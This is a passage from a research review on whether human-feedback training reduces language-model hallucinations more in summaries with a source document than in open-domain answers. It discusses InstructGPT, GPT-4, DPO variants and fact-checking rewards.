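DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning disappeared in the two larger models. Size made more difference than training, since the original 3-billion-parameter model was more faithful than any version of the 1.5-billion one. All the models had the documents, so the larger ones must have been better at using them. This supports the version of the knowledge account in which a model counts as having information only if it can extract that information from its input. Alternatively, the larger models may already have avoided the inserted kinds of error, and training on those errors may have taught them little about the subtler ones they still made.

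The way the researchers inserted errors also mattered. For the smallest model, replacing names and other factual details gave a faithfulness score of 0.71, slightly below supervised fine-tuning. The score rose to 0.77 when they also rewrote one sentence to include unsupported information, but returned to 0.71 when they instead rewrote at least half of the summary. They suspected that heavy rewriting had changed the style as well as the facts, so the model learned to prefer the style of the good summaries. Ordinary human comparisons have the same weakness, since the preferred summary may differ from the rejected one in length, structure and wording.

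A developer can also penalize the false words directly. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o mark the unsupported parts of summaries written by four smaller models. Their most effective method, called unlikelihood training, adds the following loss for each marked token, multiplied by a weight that the researchers set:

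$$-\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token. If $p$ is 0.9, the loss is 2.3, and if $p$ is 0.1, it is 0.11. The training therefore pushes hardest against errors that the model was likely to make. This method and two others produced more faithful summaries than supervised fine-tuning on error-free summaries alone. Identifying the errors taught the models something that good examples didn't. GPT-4o also powered one of the three measures used to judge the results.

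Many of the errors that GPT-4o marked came from short, simple texts. It found unsupported statements in 83% of Llama 3.2 1B's summaries of chat conversations, compared with 30% for the larger Llama 3.1 8B. In one eight-message conversation, Pam asks Robert to collect balloons and he asks her to text him the address. A model trained only on error-free summaries wrote that Robert would provide the address. Any rater who read the messages could catch this mistake, and they contained all the information the model needed to avoid it.

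These experiments show that models become more faithful when the training signal focuses on factual errors. They don't show whether human preferences give a weaker signal because raters miss errors or because raters trade accuracy for coverage, since automatic labeling avoids both problems.

### Errors that leave every fact in place

A summary can mislead even if it contains no invented names or dates. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowered blood pressure in 40 men over sixty, and a summary states that the drug lowers blood pressure. The summary doesn't contradict the trial, but its claim is much broader. A rater has to notice the missing qualification to catch this.

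*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B drew overly broad conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases. Most models did so even when prompted to be accurate, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

The verification-failure account predicts this for subtle errors. If raters rarely notice a missing qualification, and the broader sentence is shorter or more striking, training could make overgeneralization more common. But the low-weight account can explain it equally well, because a rater might notice the broader claim and accept it as a reasonable simplification. The study also compared finished models that differed in many ways, so it can't show whether feedback training caused the problem.

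### Which predictions the summaries support

The verification-failure account fits the evidence best if "checkable" means quick to check, not just possible to check. GPT-2's labelers had the full text, but feedback training greatly improved accuracy only when the model copied sentences they could recognize. It did little to reduce false paraphrases, which take more work to catch. Raters with a source document may therefore have less of an advantage over raters of open-domain answers than the three-sentence bridge example suggests.

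The explanation that labelers gave errors too little weight fits Stiennon's results, in which coverage improved more than accuracy. The labelers were closely supervised and paid hourly, and they worked with short posts and instructions that placed accuracy third. The summaries' accuracy ratings still improved, so the labelers didn't ignore errors, though they may have given them too little weight.

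Missing knowledge can't account for all of the errors. When Roit and colleagues changed the reward, the share of unsupported summaries that the same T5 model produced from the same BBC articles fell from 72.7% to 43.4%. The reward therefore affects how well a model uses a document, as model size and misleading examples clearly do.

None of these experiments can show whether feedback training reduces closed-domain errors more than open-domain ones. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same models questions without a source document, before and after feedback training.

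## Whether closed-domain errors fell further than open-domain errors in the same models

OpenAI measured both kinds of error in two of its models, InstructGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. Its main figures show closed-domain errors falling further in both models, which fits the verification-failure account. But the InstructGPT result reverses when the model is compared with a different baseline, and the GPT-4 result doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

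### InstructGPT compared with GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues measured closed-domain errors by having labelers mark whether each output contained made-up information. The prompts came from OpenAI customers who had supplied no training data. Labelers found hallucinations in 41% of GPT-3's outputs on closed-domain tasks and 21% of InstructGPT's.

The researchers measured open-domain errors with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. People judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. InstructGPT's gains over GPT-3 were "small but significant", but the smallest InstructGPT model (1.3 billion parameters) did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

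Closed-domain hallucination halved while answers to open-domain questions improved only a little, as the verification-failure account predicts. But GPT-3 had received neither supervised fine-tuning nor feedback training, so this comparison combines the effects of both.

GPT-3 also often failed to attempt the task. When someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a list of similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. A model that responds to a document this way will write many things that aren't in the document. Teaching it to follow instructions removes those errors even if no rater catches a false fact.

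### InstructGPT compared with the supervised model

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, came out a few weeks before the paper. In it, OpenAI also gave results for a model with supervised fine-tuning only:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain hallucination (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
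| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

The post's rate for InstructGPT is lower than the paper's 21%, and neither publication explains why. The paper's chart shows the model trained with and without the extra term that rewards predicting ordinary text, so the two figures may refer to different versions. The supervised model's rate is far below both figures.

Closed-domain errors fell further than open-domain errors relative to GPT-3, but not relative to the supervised model. Relative to GPT-3, closed-domain hallucination fell by 58% and the TruthfulQA failure rate fell by 24%. Relative to the supervised model, closed-domain hallucination rose by 121%, while the TruthfulQA failure rate fell by 26%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore accounts for all of the improvement in closed-domain hallucination and none of the improvement on TruthfulQA.

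The supervised model's low rate fits Goldberg's view that imitation works well when the labeler and the model have the same text. The later rise is a problem for the verification-failure account, which predicts that feedback training helps most where raters have a document to check.

However, the supervised model's rate is not an exact measure of the rate before reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues trained that model for 16 passes through the demonstrations, but they started reinforcement learning from a different supervised model, trained for only two passes with some ordinary pretraining text mixed in. Reinforcement learning reduced the hallucination rate only if this starting model hallucinated in more than 17.2% of its closed-domain outputs, which is more than twice the rate of the model trained for 16 passes.

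Output length could also explain the rise. The contractors' demonstrations were mostly short, with a median of 18 tokens for the prompts they wrote themselves. A model that imitates them closely will tend to write short answers, which have less room for errors. If every word in both models' outputs has the same fixed chance of introducing a hallucination, making the outputs 2.3 times as long would be enough to raise the rate from 7.8% to 17.2%. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the supervised model's responses might be very short or degenerate, but they were discussing a test of toxic language, not closed-domain tasks.

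### Labelers preferred the model with more hallucinations

Labelers marked the hallucinations in these outputs, so they could notice them, at least when they had to check for them on a form. Yet they generally preferred InstructGPT's outputs to the supervised model's. They also judged 90.2% of InstructGPT's outputs appropriate for a customer assistant, compared with 88.0% of the supervised model's.

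This fits the low-weight account, and the labelers' instructions help explain it. Labelers put helpfulness first during training, but for the final evaluations, the researchers told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more. Labelers were still to prefer an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, unless the stakes were high, as in medical or legal advice. Under that rule, a full summary of the Harlow Street article with an invented opening date could beat a thin but accurate one. The rule applied to ratings of overall quality, and labelers answered the hallucination question separately.

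The bias towards hallucination needn't have been large. InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from its starting model had a $\beta$ of 0.02. Suppose the starting model hallucinated in 7.8% of closed-domain outputs and every hallucinating output had the same small advantage in reward. A rise to 17.2% multiplies the odds of hallucination by about 2.5, so at the optimum the advantage would be

$$0.02 \times \ln 2.5 \approx 0.018$$

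A reward model learns a gap of that size if labelers prefer the output with hallucinations in just over 50% of comparisons. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the actual share would have been higher, but labelers who were almost indifferent to hallucinations could still have produced the increase.

The reward model could also have introduced the bias. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for every version of InstructGPT, including the one with 175 billion. In a test with separate groups of labelers, such reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the preferences of a group they hadn't been trained on. Even if a labeler noticed an invented detail and rejected the output, the reward model might not have learned to compare outputs with their source documents.

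### Feedback training also hurt reading comprehension

Reading tests provide another closed-domain comparison, with reference answers in place of labelers' judgements. In SQuADv2, QuAC and DROP, a model answers questions about a passage. In the first two, it also has to recognize when the passage doesn't contain the answer. The F1 score measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference, with 100 as a perfect match. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the largest models scored:

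| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | Feedback training without the pretraining term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

Without the pretraining term, the feedback-trained model scored 8 to 14 F1 points below the supervised model. Adding the term eliminated most or all of this drop. F1 is a loose measure of faithfulness, because a correct answer loses points if it's wordier than the reference. Still, the drop suggests that optimizing for labelers' preferences can make a model worse at using text in its prompt.

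Missing information can't be the cause, since every model had the same passages. The knowledge account could explain the drop only if feedback training damaged the model's ability to extract answers and further training on predicting ordinary text restored it. Such damage could explain some of the extra hallucinations even if raters missed and forgave no errors.

### TruthfulQA mostly tests common misconceptions

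TruthfulQA is a poor stand-in for facts that raters can't check. Many people know that coughing won't stop a heart attack, and others could find out with a quick search. The model has probably read both the myth and the correction. Raters can't easily check the opening date of an obscure bridge, though, and the model probably hasn't read it. A model could therefore get much better at TruthfulQA while still inventing just as many dates.

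The benchmark's creators also chose some of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which made GPT-3 look unusually bad. When Ouyang and colleagues left those questions out, InstructGPT's advantage shrank by a couple of percentage points but remained significant.

The usual score, which counts answers that are both true and informative, hides some of the effect of supervised fine-tuning. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. Ouyang and colleagues also had specially trained models grade the answers, which gives this breakdown for the largest models:

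| Model | False | True but uninformative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.6% | 3.3% | 25.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 48.5% | 24.4% | 27.1% |
| InstructGPT | 28.8% | 2.3% | 68.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning cut false answers by about a third, but mostly replaced them with uninformative answers. Feedback training cut false answers by a further 41%, and nearly all of InstructGPT's true answers were informative.

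However, the automatic scores overstated the gains from feedback training. In the published version of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing this out. This is why the gains in the table look large even though people had judged them to be small. OpenAI doesn't state in its post whether people or automatic graders produced its TruthfulQA scores, so the rise from 20.6% to 41.3% may also be overstated.

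### Raters can discourage false claims without checking them

Open-domain errors can fall even if labelers don't look anything up. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to reward outputs that admitted uncertainty, and a labeler can recognize a cautious answer without knowing whether a confident one is right. They suspected that this instruction made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result.

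In the toy model, a rater who suspects that a detail they can't check is invented gives it a lower score on average. Rewarding humility has a similar effect, and it could reduce open-domain errors as much as closed-domain errors, even if raters can check only closed-domain errors.

The researchers also generally told labelers to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to judge. The verification-failure account assumes that raters judge answers they can't check and so reward invented ones. If raters skip those answers, the reward model has no comparisons of them to learn from, and its scores on such topics depend on how it generalizes from easier ones. Skipping therefore weakens the mechanism by which feedback training would increase open-domain hallucination, but it doesn't directly train the model to stop hallucinating.

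InstructGPT still made some errors that any labeler could have caught. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed one to "some experts". The evaluation instructions told labelers that an output should reject a false premise, such as the premise that Hillary Clinton went to jail. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that few training prompts had contained false premises, so the model hadn't learned how to respond. That would explain the errors even if raters noticed and penalized every mistake they saw, because feedback training can directly correct only the mistakes the model makes on the training prompts.

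### GPT-4's two gains

In its internal evaluations, OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. Both models had been through feedback training and had different base models, so these figures don't compare one model before and after feedback.

The training data also differed. GPT-4 rewrote its own outputs to produce the data for closed-domain errors, while the data for open-domain errors came from user reports and labeled comparisons. The larger closed-domain gain may therefore reflect how easily a model can check a summary against a document. That would support a broader version of the verification-failure account, in which errors fall wherever a person or a machine can check them, but it would be little evidence of what human raters catch.

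OpenAI also used GPT-4 as a classifier, alongside human evaluations, to grade the closed-domain results. If GPT-4 tends to miss a certain kind of hallucination, it would leave that kind in the "clean" rewrites used for training and miss it again when grading. Roit and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness, since one classifier supplied both the reward and the entailment score.

The open-domain test has a different bias. OpenAI built it from real outputs that had been flagged as not factual, and described its factual evaluations as adversarially designed. A test built from older models' mistakes favors a new model. If two models each answered 70% of all questions correctly but made unrelated mistakes, then on a test made up only of the first model's mistakes, the first would score 0% and the second 70%, although neither is better overall. If the flagged outputs came mostly from GPT-3.5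 models, this bias would have exaggerated the 19-point gain. The true difference between the closed-domain and open-domain gains could then be larger than OpenAI reported.

### Why percentage points don't settle the comparison

The verification-failure account predicts that closed-domain errors should fall by a larger proportion, and OpenAI didn't publish the overall starting rates needed to calculate this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that GPT-3.5 made errors on 50% of the closed-domain tests and 30% of the open-domain ones:

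| Kind of error | GPT-3.5 (invented) | GPT-4 | Fall in points | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain | 50% | 21% | 29 | 58% |
| Open-domain | 30% | 11% | 19 | 63% |

In this case, open-domain errors fell further. More generally, if $c$ and $o$ are the starting rates for closed-domain and open-domain errors, closed-domain errors fell by the larger proportion only if

$$\frac{29}{c} > \frac{19}{o}, \quad\text{or}\quad c < 1.53\,o$$

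OpenAI designed the open-domain test to be hard, so GPT-3.5's open-domain error rate was probably high. If it was 50%, closed-domain errors fell by the larger proportion unless GPT-3.5's closed-domain error rate was above 76%. So closed-domain errors probably fell further as a proportion too.

The answer can also depend on whether we compare proportions or odds. Feedback training acts on the odds of one output over another. In the invented example, the odds of a closed-domain error fall by a factor of 3.8 and the odds of an open-domain error by a factor of 3.5, so closed-domain errors fall further by this measure. Such a small difference is weak evidence that either kind of error fell further.

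### GPT-4 before and after feedback training

OpenAI gives one comparison that holds the base model fixed, using a version of TruthfulQA that asks the model to pick the true statement from a set that includes appealing false ones. GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before feedback training, but much better after it. OpenAI credits its measures against hallucination with raising accuracy from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%, so wrong answers fell from about 70% to 40%, a relative drop of about 43%. OpenAI didn't check whether TruthfulQA questions had appeared in the feedback training data.

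Feedback training seems to have improved GPT-4 by changing which statements it chose when a familiar saying conflicted with the truth. For instance, the model learned to reject the proverb that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. But it still answered "Presley" instead of "Perkins" when asked for the surname of a guitarist and singer named Elvis who was the son of an actor. The improvement probably didn't come from learning more facts, since the base model and the feedback-trained model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tested.

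Feedback training also made the model's calibration worse. The base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, so answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. After training, its probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely. This matters for open-domain questions because a model has to separate its reliable answers from its doubtful ones to abstain at the right times. However, calibration on multiple-choice questions is only indirect evidence about how often a model invents dates.

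The 43% fall covers only open-domain errors. OpenAI gave no closed-domain results for the base model, so the two kinds of error can't be compared to test the verification-failure account. Even the open-domain result is limited, because it concerns misconceptions that raters could often recognize. Chaduvula and colleagues reported results before and after ordinary DPO, but they didn't separate the two kinds of error.

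### Comparing finished models

*HALoGEN* (2025) tested many finished models on tasks including summarization, biographies and scientific references. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the most factual models both at summarizing and simplifying a source text and at writing biographies without one. But GPT-4 and Alpaca 7B invented scientific references less often than the other models. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca, a small model, by imitation and without human comparisons, so its result shows that a model can do relatively well on a hard-to-check kind of error without feedback training.

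*HALoGEN* also found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about equally factual on tasks that a model should answer, although GPT-4 was better at refusing requests it should refuse. OpenAI's internal factual tests had shown large gains for GPT-4. The results may differ because OpenAI designed its tests to be hard for models, which could have exaggerated GPT-4's advantage. The two sets of tests also covered different tasks and perhaps different versions of the models.

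The choice of task affects hallucination rates more than most differences between models do. In *HALoGEN*, GPT-4's hallucination rate ranged from 3% to 86% across the six kinds of task that it should answer. An "open-domain hallucination rate" averaged over such tasks therefore depends mainly on which tasks the researchers include.

Knowing a model's exact hallucination rates on both kinds of task after feedback training isn't enough to determine how much the training changed them. Suppose a model hallucinates in 5% of its summaries and 40% of its answers to factual questions. Feedback training might have lowered the summary rate from 50%, or the rate might have been 5% from the start because the model copied facts from the articles it summarized. The verification-failure account predicts the drop, while the knowledge account is compatible with a rate that was low from the start.

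### Rates with different denominators

Closed-domain and open-domain error rates often measure different things. A summarization test may count the share of summaries that contain any unsupported statement. If every summary makes ten claims, one of them unsupported, the error rate is 100% by summary and 10% by claim. A test of short factual questions usually has one claim per answer, so the two ways of counting give the same result.

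Abstention causes a further problem. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini got similar shares of questions right, but only the second abstained often. Three reasonable definitions of a hallucination rate give very different figures for them:

| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75% | 26% |
| Questions the model attempted | 76% | 54% |
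| Questions it didn't answer correctly | 99% | 33% |

The last definition measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer, so this rate can rise even as the model makes fewer errors. If a model goes from 50 right, 25 wrong and 25 abstentions to 80 right, 15 wrong and 5 abstentions, its wrong answers fall from 25% to 15% of all questions but rise from 50% to 75% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Summarization has no direct equivalent, because a model that is unsure of a detail can leave it out and still write the summary.

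A fair comparison would start with one supervised model and measure both kinds of error immediately before and after feedback training. Graders who hadn't supplied the training comparisons would check each claim in a summary against the source document and each claim in an open-domain answer against outside research. They would count false claims as a share of all claims and record abstentions and omissions separately. The open-domain questions would need to include both common misconceptions and obscure facts.

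## What happens when the reward can check facts

In a closed-domain task, both the model and the rater have the source document, while in an open-domain task neither does. If closed-domain errors fall more, the cause could therefore be the rater's access to the document or the model's. To separate these effects, researchers have to give the document to one and withhold it from the other.

### Four combinations of access

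In the table, "the reward" means the rater, reward model or automatic fact-checker that scores the outputs. The last three columns show the change each account predicts relative to the supervised model.

| Model has the document | Reward has it | Example | Verification-failure account | Knowledge account | Low-weight account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Summarizing a supplied article | Errors fall a lot | Few errors remain, since the model can copy | Errors fall a little, and obvious ones survive |
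| No | No | Answering from memory | Errors stay or rise | Guessing continues | Errors stay or rise |
| No | Yes | Answering from memory, scored against sources | Errors fall a lot | Errors fall only through abstention and omission | Errors fall a little, unless the reward also penalizes them more |
| Yes | No | Answering from an article the rater can't see | Errors stay or rise | Few errors remain | Errors stay or rise |

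The case where only the reward has the evidence is especially useful, because any fall in errors must come from the reward. Goldberg's proposed scorer, which uses a human-written answer, is one example, and giving raters a search engine is another. Entailment rewards for summaries are not, because the summarizer also has the document.

Most experiments of this kind use an automatic checker that scores only accuracy. It catches more errors than human raters do and penalizes them more heavily, so the results can't show whether raters miss errors or forgive them.

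### Preference pairs built from fact checks

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 and Llama 2, both now old models. They automated the checking because people are slow at it. By one estimate they cite, a professional takes about nine minutes to fact-check a machine-written biography.

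The researchers started with ten machine-written biographies of each of 296 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into individual claims, and a smaller model checked every claim against the person's Wikipedia article. A biography's score was the share of its claims that the article supported. Any two biographies of the same person with different scores became a preference pair, giving up to 45 pairs per person. The researchers did the same with answers to questions about 150 medical conditions, then trained the models on the pairs with DPO. For the test, the models wrote about new people and conditions without access to Wikipedia.

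These are the average numbers of right and wrong claims per answer for Llama 2:

| Training | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical: right | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat (includes RLHF) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| DPO, pairs scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, pairs scored by model confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

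When preference pairs were scored against Wikipedia, the number of wrong claims in biographies fell by 61% and the number of right claims rose by 40%. Shorter or more evasive answers can't explain the rise in right claims. The people in the test were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model must already have had facts about them that the supervised version didn't use. Human evaluators checked Llama 1's answers against the relevant Wikipedia articles and confirmed the improvement. The share of accurate claims rose from 58% to 85% in biographies and from 66% to 84% in medical answers.

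The last row of the table does not fit well with a strict reading of the verification-failure account, because that reward used no outside evidence. Tian and colleagues turned each claim into a question, had Llama 1 answer it 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of answers that agreed. Wrong claims in Llama 2's biographies fell by 60%, almost as much as when the reward used Wikipedia, though right claims also fell slightly. Evidently, a reward can penalize guesses without checking a document if the model's answers vary more when it is guessing. The method was less reliable on medical questions, where Llama 1 made slightly more wrong claims after training.

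The researchers also trained Llama 2 Chat further on pairs of responses scored against Wikipedia. The average number of wrong claims per biography fell from 6.4 to 4.1, while the number of correct claims rose slightly, so the model's earlier training, including RLHF, had left avoidable errors. On medical questions, the same method reduced the average number of wrong claims only from 5.5 to 5.3.

### What factuality-aware DPO measures

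The method of Chaduvula and colleagues produced a larger fall on paper. Ordinary DPO raised Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate from 18.2% to 23.8%, and the factuality-aware version cut Qwen3-8B's from 42.4% to 8.4%. Those two results come from different models, however, and ordinary DPO had already helped Qwen3-8B. The fuller results for five models are:

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | Swapped labels only | Factuality margin only | Both |
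|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

The "before" models had already been through instruction tuning, so these aren't comparisons with a purely supervised model.

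Swapping the labels imitates a rater who catches errors that the original raters missed or let pass. The margin gives factual differences more weight, and it helped more than swapping in four of the five models. That seems to favor the low-weight account, but the formula complicates matters. For each pair, ordinary DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $m$ measures how much more the trained model favors the preferred answer than the starting model did. The factuality-aware version replaces $m$ with

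$$m - \lambda\,(h_l - h_w)$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are 1 if the preferred and rejected answers contain a hallucination and 0 if they don't. In these runs $\lambda$ was 100. If only the rejected answer is false, the formula subtracts 100, and the pair keeps pulling on the model long after the model ranks it correctly. If only the preferred answer is false, the formula adds 100. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common choice, the starting loss on that pair drops from 0.69 to about 0.00005, so the pair teaches the model almost nothing. Taken literally, the margin therefore also removes the comparisons in which a falsehood won, and the experiment doesn't isolate weight from detection.

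The measurement is a bigger problem. GPT-4o-mini labeled the training answers as factual or not, without reference documents, and then scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 10, with scores below 5 counted as hallucinations. Some of the training errors were also artificial, made by having a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three mistakes. The trained models may have learned to avoid whatever GPT-4o-mini marks down, which isn't always false. In one published example, it gave an answer about breaking an agency's encryption 1 out of 10 for factuality, largely because the request was illegal, and gave a refusal 9. GPT-4o-mini's scores did correlate well with human judgements on a sample ($r = 0.8$).

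The effects on other tests were much smaller. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general prompts, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate was 1.7% before training and 3.0% after factuality-aware DPO. The most convincing gain was on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, which doesn't use GPT-4o-mini and gives no credit for abstaining. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy there was 50.0% before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after factuality-aware DPO.

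### Rewards that look up the evidence

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) built a reward that checks answers against web pages. They took prompts from real chatbot conversations and saved up to ten relevant pages for each. During training, Qwen3-8B answered from memory, and a larger model compared the answer with the most relevant passages. The reward was 1 if the larger model found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The researchers also tried two other rewards: the share of claims that the pages supported, and a language model's rating of overall quality, made without the pages.

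| Reward | Long answers: wrong claims | Short questions: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| Overall quality, no pages | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| Share of claims supported by the pages | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| No contradiction with the pages | 37.5% | 27.6% |

The model always answered from memory, and its error rate depended heavily on the reward. This is hard to reconcile with a knowledge account in which scoring plays no role. The result does less to distinguish between the other two accounts, because the quality judge and the fact-checking reward used different criteria as well as different information. When the researchers corrected the factual error in one sample answer, the judge's score rose by only 0.1 on a 10-point scale. The judge may have largely failed to detect the error, or it may have given the error little weight.

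This reward also misses some errors, because it penalizes only contradictions. An answer that the bridge opened in 1931 gets no reward if a saved page gives the year as 1954, but it passes if no page gives a year. Chen and colleagues dropped prompts with fewer than three usable pages, so the training favored well-documented subjects over the obscure facts that raters find hardest to check.

The model improved mostly by making fewer claims. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The number of incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. Unlike Llama 2 in the earlier experiment, the model didn't produce more correct claims.

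The same happened on two sets of short questions, one about general facts (PopQA) and one about science (GPQA). The published error and abstention rates imply this breakdown:

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 20% | 71% | 8% |
| PopQA, after | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| GPQA, before | 49% | 50% | 1% |
| GPQA, after | 44% | 28% | 28% |

When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was almost the same before and after training: 20.2% and 20.6% on PopQA, and 48.2% and 48.8% on GPQA. The model hadn't gained or lost much knowledge, but it had learned which questions to decline. On PopQA, it went from attempting about 92% of questions to 45%. If it had chosen which questions to attempt at random, the share of all questions it answered correctly would have halved to about 10%, but it fell only to 18%.

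A reward for avoiding errors can also lead a model to say too little. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, training produced very short, uninformative responses. With a stronger penalty, the answers were still shorter than before but did about as well in general quality comparisons.

In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) checked the model's reasoning as well as its answer. An automatic checker gave each sentence of the reasoning +1 if Wikipedia passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. Training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions with this reward, along with 8,000 math problems, raised its accuracy at picking the correct one of two candidate answers from 48% to 83%. Abstaining or writing less doesn't help on such a test, and responses were about as long as those of a model rewarded only for correct final answers.

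Better knowledge may not be the reason either. Guessing between two options should give about 50%, but several models in the comparison scored far lower, one of them 11.6%. Some of those failures probably came from not following the test's format, which training could fix without improving the model's knowledge.

### Giving the model documents as well

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, varied both the reward and the model's access to documents. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions with known answers, either from memory or with retrieved documents in the prompt. One reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so it scored an abstention no better than an error. The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For Llama, the averages over four sets of questions were:

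| Documents | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None (original model) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Abstention scored as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | Abstention scored 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None (original model) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Abstention scored as an error | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Abstention scored 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

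Giving the original model documents raised its share of right answers but didn't lower its share of wrong ones, because it also abstained less. When the reward scored abstention as 0, wrong answers fell by 61% without documents and 65% with them. For Qwen, they fell by 79% and 69%. Once the reward could detect errors in both settings and scored them below abstentions, errors fell by roughly similar proportions with and without documents, as the verification-failure account predicts.

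The knowledge account explains what replaced the errors. Some of Llama's wrong answers became right ones when it had documents, while nearly all of them became abstentions when it didn't. Qwen gained no right answers in either setting, so having the information didn't guarantee that training would teach a model to use it.

Wei and colleagues also trained both models with a version of RLHF, and on average the results resemble what the verification-failure account predicts for human raters. Llama's wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 49.6% with documents and rose from 53.1% to 57.8% without them. Qwen's moved in the same directions by about a point. But the pattern did not hold on CRAG, the only question set also used for training. There, RLHF cut Llama's wrong answers by 21% without documents and only 9% with them. The average rise without documents came entirely from the other three sets. Also,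 unless whoever supplied the preferences saw the documents when the model did, the results are not evidence about what raters can check.

Retrieval isn't quite a closed-domain task. The retrieved documents can be irrelevant or wrong, and the researchers graded answers against the known truth, so a model could repeat a document faithfully and still be marked wrong.

As in Kang and colleagues' experiment, the reward for abstaining determines how confident a model must be in an answer before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. If a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $r$, the probability that the answer is right must exceed $(1+r)/2$.

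On CRAG with documents, Llama gave these results:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1. The next increase reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

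### Whether caution spreads to facts nobody checks

Raters catch only closed-domain errors, but training against those errors could also reduce open-domain ones if the model becomes more cautious about claims that raters can't check.

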